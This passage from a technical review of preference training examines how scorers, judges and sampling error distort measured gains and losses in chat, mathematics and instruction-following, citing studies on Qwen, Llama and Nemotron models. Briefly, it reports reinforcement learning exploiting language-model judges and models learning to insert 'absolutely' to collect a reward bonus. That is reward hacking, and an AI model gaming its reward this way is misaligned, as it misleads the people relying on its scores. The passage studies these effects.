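They also tried combining the judge with verifiable rewards, using 70% judge-scored prompts and 30% prompts with answers that a program could check, but the mixture failed. The training software discarded groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, since equal rewards provide no training signal. This removed 35% to 49% of the checkable groups but none of the judge-scored ones, so checkable prompts made up only about 18% to 22% of what remained.

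Replacing the program with a judge would avoid discarding these groups but bring back the risk of exploitation. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that when language models without special training judge mathematics, reinforcement learning easily exploits them.

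## Qwen3.5-4B on financial filings: a false loss and a real one

A program that checks answers avoids a judge's biases but can still mark a correct answer wrong. If training changes how a model writes its answers, such errors can look like a lost ability. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, found both a false loss and a real one in the same training runs.

Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, eight times with different random seeds. Yuan pre-registered the study, fixing the main tests and the criteria for each conclusion before the decisive runs. Two seeds repeated pilot runs, so only six produced new results. Yuan made the repository public only in October 2026, so the plan's dates rest on Yuan's own records.

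### Training and tasks

Yuan started with a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on questions about company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and trained it on 549 preference pairs. In 378 of them, the preferred answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shorter version without the numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171, both answers were tool calls (structured requests to another program), and the rejected one named the wrong tool.

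The training used DPO with average log-probabilities per token and an added SFT term:

$$m = \beta\big[(\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)) - (\ell_\theta(y_l)-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) - \lambda\,\ell_\theta(y_w)$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $y$, under either the model in training or the reference model. The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the two answers apart, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the SFT term. Yuan set both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ to 0.5. A margin of 3 therefore means the gap in log-probability per token between the two answers has grown by 6, a factor of about 400 in probability.

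Yuan tested the model on three tasks, with 160 questions each:

- **Extraction:** read a passage and return the company's ticker symbol, the section of the filing and the filing date.
- **Tool calling:** choose the right tool and fill in its arguments.
- **Routing:** sort a query into one of five categories and output only the label, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

The preference pairs included tool calls but no examples of extraction or routing.

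### The false loss in extraction

About halfway through training, when the margin had reached 3, extraction accuracy averaged only 61.6% under strict matching. In one run, the scorer marked 72 of the 160 answers wrong, but 69 of those had the right ticker, date and section and differed from the key only in format, such as writing the section as "1" instead of "Item 1". Once Yuan's scorer accepted equivalent forms, average accuracy was 98.8%, slightly above the starting model's 97.5%.

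At this point, the share of answers with an altered section name ranged from 3% to 77% across seeds. By the end of training, the average had fallen from 37% to 9%. The size of the false loss therefore depended heavily on the seed and on when the model was tested.

Whether this counts as a false loss depends on what the score is for. A program that expects "Item 1" might reject "1", so the change could matter in a working product. But the model could still find the section, and a line of code could restore the missing word.

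Yuan wrote the more flexible scoring rule after seeing the problem in the pilot runs, but finalized it before running the six new seeds. The rule ignores only the word "Item", section titles and letter case, so it isn't loose enough to accept wrong answers.

### Misread answers in other tests

GSM8K has the same problem in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source evaluation program. The harness has two rules for finding an answer. The strict rule looks for a number in a prescribed format, and the flexible rule takes the last number in the response.

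*vSkipper* (2026) used both rules to compare Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version that skips some of its layers to save computation. The modified model scored 5.5 points lower under the flexible rule but 5.3 points higher under the strict one. The strict rule could not extract a solution from 20.5% of the original model's answers, including ones with a dollar sign before the number. In 2.9% of the modified model's answers, the flexible rule extracted a closing line such as "Confidence: 95%" instead of the solution. Using the strict rule where it worked and the flexible rule otherwise gave a loss of 3.3 points.

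*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar reversal between two ways of compressing a model's stored context. One looked better on GSM8K under the strict rule, but under the flexible rule the two had 816 and 818 correct answers.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) used human readers instead of a program to score the answers. This raised Claude 3 Opus's measured accuracy on GSM8K from 80.2% to 95.5% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 89.8% to 95.2%, which nearly eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's lead of almost ten points.

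Training can make these errors worse by changing the answer format. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B before and after further training with CRISP, which teaches a model to write shorter solutions. The prompt specified a final line beginning with "Answer:", but the original model usually put its answer in a LaTeX box, the format it had learned earlier. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, under three scoring rules.

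| Scoring rule | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line only, compared as text | 18.55 | 84.97 | +66.42 |
| "Answer:" line or box, compared as text | 78.15 | 85.70 | +7.55 |
| Standard mathematical parser, compared algebraically | 96.35 | 93.00 | −3.35 |

The algebraic rule treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, which makes it the best of the three for the original model. But it missed some of the trained model's answers, such as words or letters on an "Answer:" line with no box. Reading both formats raised the trained model's score by 3.2 points and the original's by at most 0.7, which leaves a loss of less than one point.

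Few-shot prompts, which show the model several worked examples before the question, can also penalize chat models. The scorer may look for the answer format used in the examples, while a chat model may keep to the style it learned in training. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes this problem on a hard mathematics test, where the prompt had five examples and the scorer looked for a fixed closing sentence. When Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 submitted models with a better parser, the average score rose by 4.66 points. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because the old scorer could not read the boxed answers they usually gave.

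Preference training could make a model less likely to copy the examples, which would lower its score without any loss of ability. This is unlikely to be the main reason for SimPO's GSM8K loss, because the loss was larger in the test setup without examples.

Format changes can produce false gains too. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics with verifiable rewards. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the models gained an average of 22.5 points under scoring rules copied from public code. When Lyu rescored the same outputs with one rule that could read answers in a box or in ordinary text, the gain fell to 4.0 points, because training had mostly taught the models to put their answers in a box.

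Lyu found almost no false gain in a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe, so a correction from one model can't be applied to another. The check takes little work, since it needs only the saved outputs and a second scoring rule. Running it on the SimPO models would show how much of their GSM8K loss comes from misread answers.

The share of a single model's answers that a parser can't read can vary greatly between tests. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the parser failed on 0.1% of Llama-3 8B's answers to ARC-Challenge and 25.2% of its answers to GPQA. A change in answer format could therefore lower the score on one test but not another, which would look like the loss of a specific skill.

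### Truncated answers

Many models write longer responses after preference training, so an output limit that was ample for the starting model may be too short for the trained one.

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tested models at several output length limits. Almost all of the models' answers were readable, but one 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model often gave no readable answer to competition problems at limits of 128 to 512 tokens.

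Some truncated answers do reflect a real fault. The layer-skipping Llama model in *vSkipper* sometimes repeated its answer line until it was cut off. In one test under heavy load, it reached the context limit on 99 requests, compared with 3 for the original model. Raising the limit would help a model that was still working on the problem, but not one that was repeating itself.

*GEMS* (2026) separates these cases by having a person inspect every answer that the program marks wrong. If the answer is actually correct, the model gets credit. Wrong answers and responses that loop until they reach the limit count as errors. Checking by hand is practical for the 50 problems used there, and a random sample would be enough for a larger test.

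Different numbers of attempts can also distort a comparison. For *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran published models under standardized conditions. Two models' scores on the 2024 AIME differed from the published ones by 7.9 and 6.1 points. The researchers attribute such gaps partly to differences in sampling, prompts and test versions.

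### The real loss in routing

In Yuan's experiment, better scoring removed the extraction loss but not the routing loss. Routing accuracy still fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. Yuan's scorer separated invalid labels, which are format errors, from valid labels that were wrong for the query. The table gives averages over the eight seeds.

| Margin | Correct | Invalid label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
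| 0.75 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 6.73 (end) | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

The invalid labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, were made up in the style of the real ones. They do not correspond to any of the five categories, so there would be no clear reason to accept them with a more lenient parser. The scorer already ignored letter case and any text after a valid label.

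Most of the final loss came from wrong labels rather than invalid ones. Even if every invalid label had counted as correct, final accuracy would have been 74.2%, still almost 20 points below the starting model, so invalid labels account for at most about a third of the loss.

Overall accuracy is also a misleading sign of recovery. It rose by about five points between the middle and the end of training, but only because the model invented fewer labels; the share of wrong labels kept rising.

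Yuan also measured the model's probability of producing the correct answers, which does not require a parser. The average log-probability per token fell by 1.47 for routing and 0.15 for extraction, so the tokens of a correct routing label became about a quarter as probable on average, while those of a correct extraction answer kept 86% of their probability. This supports the distinction between the two losses, but changes in log-probability do not reliably show how much accuracy was lost. For tool calls, the log-probability fell by 1.04, yet accuracy fell by only 3.5 points.

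The SFT term kept the preferred answers about as probable at the end of training as at the start, and over 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less probable. The routing loss therefore occurred without likelihood displacement in the preferred answers. Yuan did not run the same training without the SFT term, so it is unclear whether the term reduced the routing loss.

Yuan suggests that routing declined most because its one-label answers are least like the long analyses that training favoured. This is plausible, but three tasks are too few to test it. Extraction may also have held up because at least 81 of its 160 questions used a company and section that also appeared in the filings used to build the preference pairs.

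### Sampling error on a 1,319-question test

A model's score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{1319}} \approx 0.0135$$

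for a model with 60% accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The standard error is thus 1.35 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.6 points either side of the score.

A comparison of two models includes the sampling error of both scores, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.35^2+1.35^2}$, or about 1.9 points. A drop from 60% to 59%, about 13 problems, is half a standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 60% of the time. A drop from 60% to 42%, about 237 problems, is more than nine standard errors, so random variation in the choice of questions is not a realistic explanation.

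With this method, an evaluator would need about 38,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question instead, since the same questions tend to be hard for both. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.9 points to 1.35, but a one-point drop on GSM8K would still be too small to distinguish from noise.

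Published standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Even at 60%, which would make the true standard error two and a half times the calculated one, an 18-point drop would be almost four standard errors.

However, a statistical test cannot detect a faulty scorer. On Yuan's 160 extraction questions, the gap between 98.8% and 61.6% is also more than nine standard errors, even though it came entirely from how the scorer treated the section names.

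This formula also doesn't cover differences between training runs. Yuan's eight runs used the same data and settings, but their routing losses ranged from 17 to 45 points. Many of the experiments on chat and mathematics scores have only one run per setting. A large loss in one of them is good evidence that the trained model got worse, but weak evidence of how much the method would lower scores on average.

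### Testing whether an ability survived

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that when a difference is not statistically significant, it may be negligible, or the test may be too small or noisy to detect an important one. Researchers often mistake such a result for evidence that nothing changed.

Equivalence testing distinguishes these cases. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) traces to drug research, where a company may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The researcher first decides how large a change would matter. Yuan chose five points in either direction. One test is then used to rule out a loss of five points or more, and the other to rule out a gain that large. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that any change is smaller than five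 points.

The same decision can be made from a 90% confidence interval, which must lie entirely between −5 and +5. For extraction, the average change over the eight seeds was −0.55 points, with a standard deviation of 2.28. The interval is

$$-0.55 \pm 1.895\times\frac{2.28}{\sqrt{8}} = -0.55 \pm 1.53$$

or about −2.1 to +1.0. The multiplier 1.895 comes from the $t$-distribution, which allows for having only eight runs. Yuan also calculated an interval that reflects the choice of questions, and required both intervals to pass. At least seven of the eight runs also had to be within five points of the starting model.

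| Task | Change in accuracy | 90% interval across seeds | 90% interval across questions | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Yes |
| Tool calling | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Routing | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | No |

The tool-calling results show why both intervals are useful. The loss was consistent across seeds, and the interval across seeds stayed within five points. But five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 newly wrong answers over the eight runs, so a different set of questions might have shown a larger loss. In most of these errors, the model called the right tool with the wrong ticker symbol.

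The result also depends on the chosen bounds, which Yuan acknowledges are a matter of judgment. With bounds of two points instead of five, even extraction would have narrowly failed. A developer of a financial product might reasonably want the stricter bounds.

The five-point standard distinguishes two earlier GSM8K losses that were both within sampling error. SimPO at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ lowered Llama's accuracy by 1.5 points, with a 90% interval of about −4.2 to +1.2, so a loss of five points is unlikely. The self-rewarding Llama 2 model lost 2.6 points over two rounds, with an interval of about −5.7 to +0.6. This is inconclusive because the interval includes both no loss and a loss of more than five points. Both intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs.

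### Limits of the experiment

Yuan trained only 0.034% of the model's parameters, using small added sets of weights in 8 of its 32 layers. A 30-point loss is striking for such a limited change, but training the whole model could have different effects. The preference pairs were also synthetic, and the two answers in each pair were easy to tell apart. Answers in ordinary preference data are often more alike, which could make likelihood displacement worse.

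All the accuracy tests used the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, as in training. When Yuan loaded the added weights onto the uncompressed model, the final margin on the training pairs was 2.95 instead of 7.12. The accuracy losses may therefore differ in the uncompressed model, but Yuan did not measure them there.

The experiment had no judge-scored test, and Yuan set the preferences when constructing the pairs instead of using a judge's ratings. It therefore provides evidence about the losses, but not about whether they accompany better chat scores. Yuan has released all 40 saved checkpoints, so other researchers could have a judge compare the checkpoints' answers to open-ended questions and see whether the answers improved as routing got worse.

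## Training runs in which both kinds of score rose

SimPO raised Gemma-2-9B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 21 points without lowering its GSM8K accuracy, and four other projects report gains in both chat and mathematics. These results are good evidence that judged scores can rise without a loss in mathematics. But two of the projects also used code to check whether models followed instructions, and those scores usually fell.

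### Chat training that left mathematics intact

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, applied DPO to reasoning models, where it has an extra source of noise. The model writes some reasoning $z$ and then an answer $y$. The preference label concerns only the answer, so DPO should ideally use the answer's total probability over every possible line of reasoning:

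$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)$$

There are far too many possible lines of reasoning to add up their probabilities, so developers use the one that the model happened to write. The loss depends heavily on the probability of that reasoning, even though nobody judged the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues sampled five responses to each question and found that, for a 7-billion-parameter model, the log-probability varied ten times as much with reasoning as without.

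Their method, Bias-Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO), has the model answer every prompt in two ways, with reasoning and with reasoning switched off. Each set of answers supplies a preference pair, and BVPO averages the two DPO gradients:

$$g=\alpha\, g_{\mathrm{trace}}+(1-\alpha)\, g_{\mathrm{empty}}$$

The second gradient involves no sampled reasoning, so the variance from that source falls to $\alpha^2$ of its original value, or a quarter when $\alpha = 0.5$. But the average gradient becomes biased, because half of it is computed for a model that isn't reasoning. Zhu and colleagues derive the value of $\alpha$ that best balances bias and variance, but the formula requires the ideal gradient, which nobody can compute, and they used 0.5 throughout.

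Before this training, DeepSeek had fine-tuned the three models on written reasoning but not on preferences. The training prompts came from UltraFeedback, and ArmoRM scored only the final answers. The table shows results with reasoning switched on. The mathematics score is the average of six tests, including MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

| Starting model | Arena-Hard: start | DPO | BVPO | Mathematics: start | DPO | BVPO |
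|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4.4 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 44.7 | 47.8 | 48.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.3 | 19.1 | 24.2 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 65.4 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 76.1 |

The paper's headline figures are gains of up to 6.8 points on Arena-Hard and up to 4.0 in mathematics, but they come from different models and different comparisons. The first is BVPO's lead over DPO on the 7-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched off, while the second is the smallest model's improvement over its starting point. A change in the six-test average has a standard error of roughly one point from random variation between attempts, so only the smallest model's gains are clearly larger than noise.

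Plain DPO also preserved math performance, so BVPO's noise reduction wasn't necessary for that. But DPO raised Arena-Hard scores by only 0.7 to 3.3 points, compared with about ten for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in Meng and colleagues' experiments. Llama also made modest chat gains with little loss when SimPO used a low learning rate. The DPO runs are therefore weak evidence that a model can make a large chat gain without a loss on objectively graded tasks, and BVPO's gains of 4 to 8 points are only somewhat stronger evidence.

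BVPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard was largest for the 7-billion-parameter model, where reasoning added the most variance, and smallest for the 8-billion-parameter one, where it added the least. This pattern fits the noise explanation, but it rests on only three models. Another possibility is that answers without reasoning are useful training data in their own right, since BVPO trains on an extra set of pairs that the DPO baseline does not use.

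### Larger chat gains and a loss in instruction-following

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's predecessor to Nemotron-Cascade 2, provides a stronger test. Preference training came straight after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward model had 72 billion parameters and learned from 82,000 preference pairs, some labelled by humans and others built from DeepSeek models' answers. Preference training took about 800 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows scores before and after this stage alone.

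| Model | Arena-Hard | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning only | 71.7 → 89.9 | 71.6 → 75.1 | 56.7 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 45.5 |
| 8B, both modes | 70.0 → 90.1 | 72.8 → 75.0 | 56.7 → 67.2 | 70.8 → 50.1 |
| 14B, reasoning only | 76.9 → 93.1 | 81.1 → 81.8 | 63.1 → 72.3 | 69.8 → 56.2 |

Arena-Hard scores rose by 16 to 20 points and programming scores by 9 to 11, although the training stage included no mathematics or competitive programming prompts. This is probably because the models stopped rambling. During training, the reward model usually gave low scores to responses that were cut off at the 12,000-token limit while still reasoning. Afterwards, the 8-billion-parameter model used far fewer reasoning tokens on LiveCodeBench and solved more problems at every difficulty level.

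Some of these gains may come from models finishing more answers rather than reasoning better. Wang and colleagues mention that small and medium-sized fine-tuned models left 15% to 20% of AIME answers incomplete at a 32,000-token limit. The reported scores were measured with a 64,000-token limit, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it. Users benefit either way, but a model that was already concise would have less to gain.

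The fall on IFEval is as large as the GSM8K losses in the SimPO experiments. Wang and colleagues attribute it partly to the reward model, which gives higher scores to qualities people like even when these conflict with a strict instruction. They also point to training prompts that resembled IFEval's. Scores on IFBench, which uses less familiar instructions, rose slightly, so the decline did not extend to every kind of instruction.

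In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found much the same pattern in smaller models. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on about 6,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used reinforcement learning on 7,500 real user prompts, with a reward model scoring the responses. They did every run twice, once with a model that planned its response in writing first and once with a model that answered directly. The table compares each fine-tuned model before and after reinforcement learning.

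| Starting model | Plans first? | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 26.8 → 46.7 | 13.0 → 18.8 | 50.5 → 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 29.7 → 52.3 | 18.8 → 19.4 | 56.0 → 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 28.8 → 51.0 | 60.8 → 65.0 | 46.6 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 33.9 → 54.0 | 63.0 → 64.4 | 56.4 → 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 33.5 → 45.6 | 28.8 → 50.6 | 70.8 → 61.2 |
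| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 34.5 → 58.7 | 40.6 → 45.2 | 72.3 → 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 28.6 → 41.6 | 54.0 → 65.8 | 61.6 → 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 33.7 → 50.5 | 62.6 → 65.0 | 66.4 → 60.1 |

Chat and mathematics scores rose in all eight runs, although several of the mathematics gains are within sampling error. Scores on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, fell in six runs, by at most 2.5 points. IFEval scores fell in seven, which Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the reward model, because a model trained on general preferences has trouble detecting whether a response obeyed a rule such as avoiding commas.

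### Gains that depend on the baseline

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as Alibaba released it, scored 74.6% on MATH-500. Fine-tuning on Gemini's answers lowered this to 54.0% for the version that answers directly, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65.8%. That is 11.8 points above the fine-tuned model but 8.8 points below Alibaba's release, so the whole procedure lowered the mathematics score even though the reinforcement learning stage did not. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 45.2% and ended at 50.6% without planning and 45.2% with it, so both versions fully recovered their losses from fine-tuning.

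A similar problem affects an older result. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, designed their method to improve chat and reasoning together. (It is unrelated to Thought Preference Optimization, which has the same initials.) Each prompt has three answers, and the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{gold}}\mid x)$$

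The first part widens the gap between a winning answer and a losing one. The second trains the model to imitate a third answer, $y_{\mathrm{gold}}$, which is usually the highest rated. Meng and colleagues' SFT term instead trained the model to imitate the winner itself. Saeidi and colleagues found that the winner's probability still fell during training under CPO, which also includes a term for imitating the winner. Using a separate answer is meant to avoid this conflict.

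The Llama 3 base model was trained in one step on 10,000 examples. The other methods first fine-tuned the base model on the same gold answers and then ran preference training.

| Training | GSM8K | MMLU | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 answers | 27.7 | 59.1 | 0 |
| Then DPO | 36.7 | 59.4 | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 20,000 answers, then DPO | 49.8 | 63.0 | 7.1 |
| Triple Preference Optimization | 52.2 | 65.3 | 6.7 |

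The new method's 15.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K shrinks to 2.4 points when DPO starts from a model fine-tuned on more data, and DPO then has the higher Arena-Hard score. The separate fine-tuning stage probably damaged the other models, which would explain the larger gap, because ten thousand chat examples are unlikely to teach a model enough academic knowledge to raise its MMLU score by six points. The base model's own scores would confirm or rule this out, but Saeidi and colleagues do not list them in this comparison.

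They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that lost 18 points on GSM8K with SimPO. Different versions of their method scored 77.2% to 78.2% on GSM8K, against 68.7% for the starting model, and 38.9 to 42.4 on Arena-Hard, against 40.9 for DPO. The apparent reversal on GSM8K may partly reflect a difference in test setup, which can move scores by many points, because they took the GSM8K scores of the starting model and the DPO model from Meng and colleagues' paper. They give no Arena-Hard score for the starting model. MMLU fell by more than a point.

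Another of their experiments suggests that imitating the gold answers protects the mathematics score. When they swapped every winner and loser in the training data, DPO's scores on GSM8K and Arena-Hard dropped to zero, while the triple method's declined but remained usable. The swapped labels trained the model to prefer the worse answers, so the gold answers must have kept its scores from collapsing. A tradeoff remained in the version that averages log-probabilities per token, where raising the target margin improved GSM8K accuracy but, at high values, sharply lowered the Arena-Hard score.

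### Comparing the possible causes

Meng and colleagues varied the starting model directly in their Gemma and Llama runs. Zhu and colleagues' runs can be compared with the second Llama run because they also used SimPO with UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM. Their three mathematics averages changed by −0.1, +1.2 and +0.5 points. Their models had learned from long written solutions, which may have made their mathematical skill harder to disturb. But their learning rate was $7\times10^{-7}$, between the setting that was safe for Llama and the one that was not, so the starting model may not fully explain these results.

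**Update size.** The SimPO learning-rate sweep remains the best evidence for this cause, because none of the four projects published both kinds of score across a range of update sizes. Nemotron-Cascade shows that preference training can be long without causing losses on objectively graded tasks. It ran for 800 steps, twice as many as DeepSeek-R1 had with preference rewards and far more than the roughly 30 in NVIDIA's next model.

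Bhaskar and colleagues used paired runs to test whether planning before answering protects math scores. After reinforcement learning, the model that planned first scored higher than its partner on AlpacaEval 2 in all four pairs, but higher on MATH-500 in only one, by 0.6 points. The models that answered directly also kept their math scores, so written planning was not what protected them. The plans were short, averaging about 260 tokens for one model, and much longer reasoning might have a different effect. However, Qwen3's small losses in thinking mode suggest that longer reasoning isn't a reliable safeguard either.

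Planning may make a faulty reward easier to exploit. When Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus for using the word "absolutely", 96% of the planning model's responses contained it after 70 steps, compared with 19% for the model that answered directly. By step 100, the word appeared in at least 95% of both models' responses.

**Checkable tasks.** Bhaskar and colleagues varied the training prompts for the Llama-3.1-8B base model, with 120 steps in each run. A program checked the mathematics answers, and the reward model scored the chat. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100. These are the results with planning:

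| Training prompts | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

The mixture got most of the possible gain in mathematics and on WildBench, but less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. It had half as many chat updates as the chat-only run, so the lower AlpacaEval score may reflect less chat training rather than a conflict. Chat-only training did not lower the mathematics score, so checkable problems were useful here but not needed to prevent a loss.

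Adding mathematics prompts can help or harm, depending on whether the reward comes from an answer key or a judge. In an early NVIDIA experiment, leaving mathematics prompts in the preference stage, where the reward model scored them, lowered the AIME 2025 score by about two points.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of reward model quality on an older 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. It scored about three points higher on AIME 2025 when trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model than with a 7-billion-parameter one, while its programming scores differed by less than a point. The smaller reward model tended to reward longer answers.

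For the Nemotron model that can run with or without reasoning, Wang and colleagues compared preference training with reasoning, without it, and with an even split of the two. The split gave the best overall results on Arena-Hard, AIME and LiveCodeBench, even though all three tests used reasoning. Zhu and colleagues also found an even split helpful using a different algorithm, BVPO with $\alpha = 0.5$, but only they attribute the benefit to lower variance.

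### Stage order and combined rewards

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA at first trained on mathematics and programming before training on preferences. They reversed the order because preference training gave the mathematics stage a stronger starting point and reduced the number of steps it needed. They also tried instruction training before preference training and reported much worse results. They ran these comparisons but published no scores for them, so the size of the effect is unknown. NVIDIA's next model put instruction training first and preference training later, so the best order evidently depends on the rest of the recipe.

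Putting preference training early leaves time to repair what it damages. In the next stage, the Nemotron models practised instructions that a program could check. A reward based only on those checks had its own flaw, since a bad summary earns full marks if it stays under the word limit. For the models that always reason, Wang and colleagues therefore combined the program with the reward model:

$$r=\begin{cases}1+\sigma(s) & \text{if the response follows the instructions}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

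Here $s$ is the reward model's score, standardized across responses to the same prompt. A response that follows the instructions gets 1.5 if its score is average and 1.73 if its score is one standard deviation above average. A response that breaks an instruction gets 0, however well written it is. With a weighted sum of the two rewards, good style could have made up for the broken instruction.

This stage raised the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's IFEval score from 45.5 to 83.3 but lowered its Arena-Hard score by 3.6 points. After further training on mathematics, programming and software repair, the finished model scored 85.8 on Arena-Hard, 83.7 on IFEval and 81.4 on AIME 2025, all well above its scores before preference training. The other two models also finished ahead on all three benchmarks. These final scores show that a developer can recover from the conflict, but they don't show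 that preference training avoided it, because thousands of additional training steps followed preference training.

### Which tests the papers report

Authors choose which tests to publish, and Zhu and colleagues had an obvious reason to emphasize mathematics, because their paper is about improving chat without harming reasoning. They report six mathematics tests but no test of knowledge or checkable instructions, so their models may have lost accuracy on IFEval, as most of the Nemotron and Bhaskar models did.

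Bhaskar and colleagues report their IFEval, MATH-500 and ZebraLogic results in an appendix, and acknowledge that a larger set of tests might change their conclusions. Their own variations on the training setup support this caution. In the main Llama-3.1-8B run with planning, accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, rose from 61.1% to 61.7%. With a newer reward model, it fell to 47.7%, while the AlpacaEval 2 score rose slightly higher than in the main run. When the fine-tuning answers came from GPT-4.1-mini instead of Gemini, MMLU-Redux accuracy fell from 68.2% to 56.3% during reinforcement learning.

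The test has 5,700 questions, so losses of 12 or 13 points are far too large to be sampling error, although a change in answer format could account for some of the lost points. The average over all seven main tests still rose in both variations, because the chat scores included in it rose by more than the knowledge score fell.

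## Controls for style, length and training strength

When a training run raises a chat score by 20 points and lowers a knowledge score by 12, each change could have several causes. Researchers can adjust the judge's scores for length and formatting, change the answers or the judge, or compare models at equal training strength. Statistical adjustment takes the least work because it needs no new answers or votes, but it can remove real improvements along with false ones.

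### The regression behind the length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences on AlpacaEval 2. It predicts the probability that model $m$'s answer to instruction $x$ beats the answer from the baseline $b$:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left((\theta_m-\theta_b) \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{n_m-n_b}{s}\right) \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

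The first term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, measures how much the judge favours the model's answers overall. In the second, $n_m$ and $n_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function keeps the length feature between −1 and 1, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ lets difficulty affect the model and the baseline differently. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions.

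Suppose the first term is −0.4 on one instruction, the instruction term is 0.1 and $\phi_{m,b}$ is 0.8. Suppose also that the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. Since $\tanh(1)$ is 0.76, the length term is 0.61 and the sum is 0.31, which gives the model a 57.7% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.3 and the chance falls to 42.6%. If the other instructions were similar, a model that seemed to beat the baseline would lose to it once the length term was removed.

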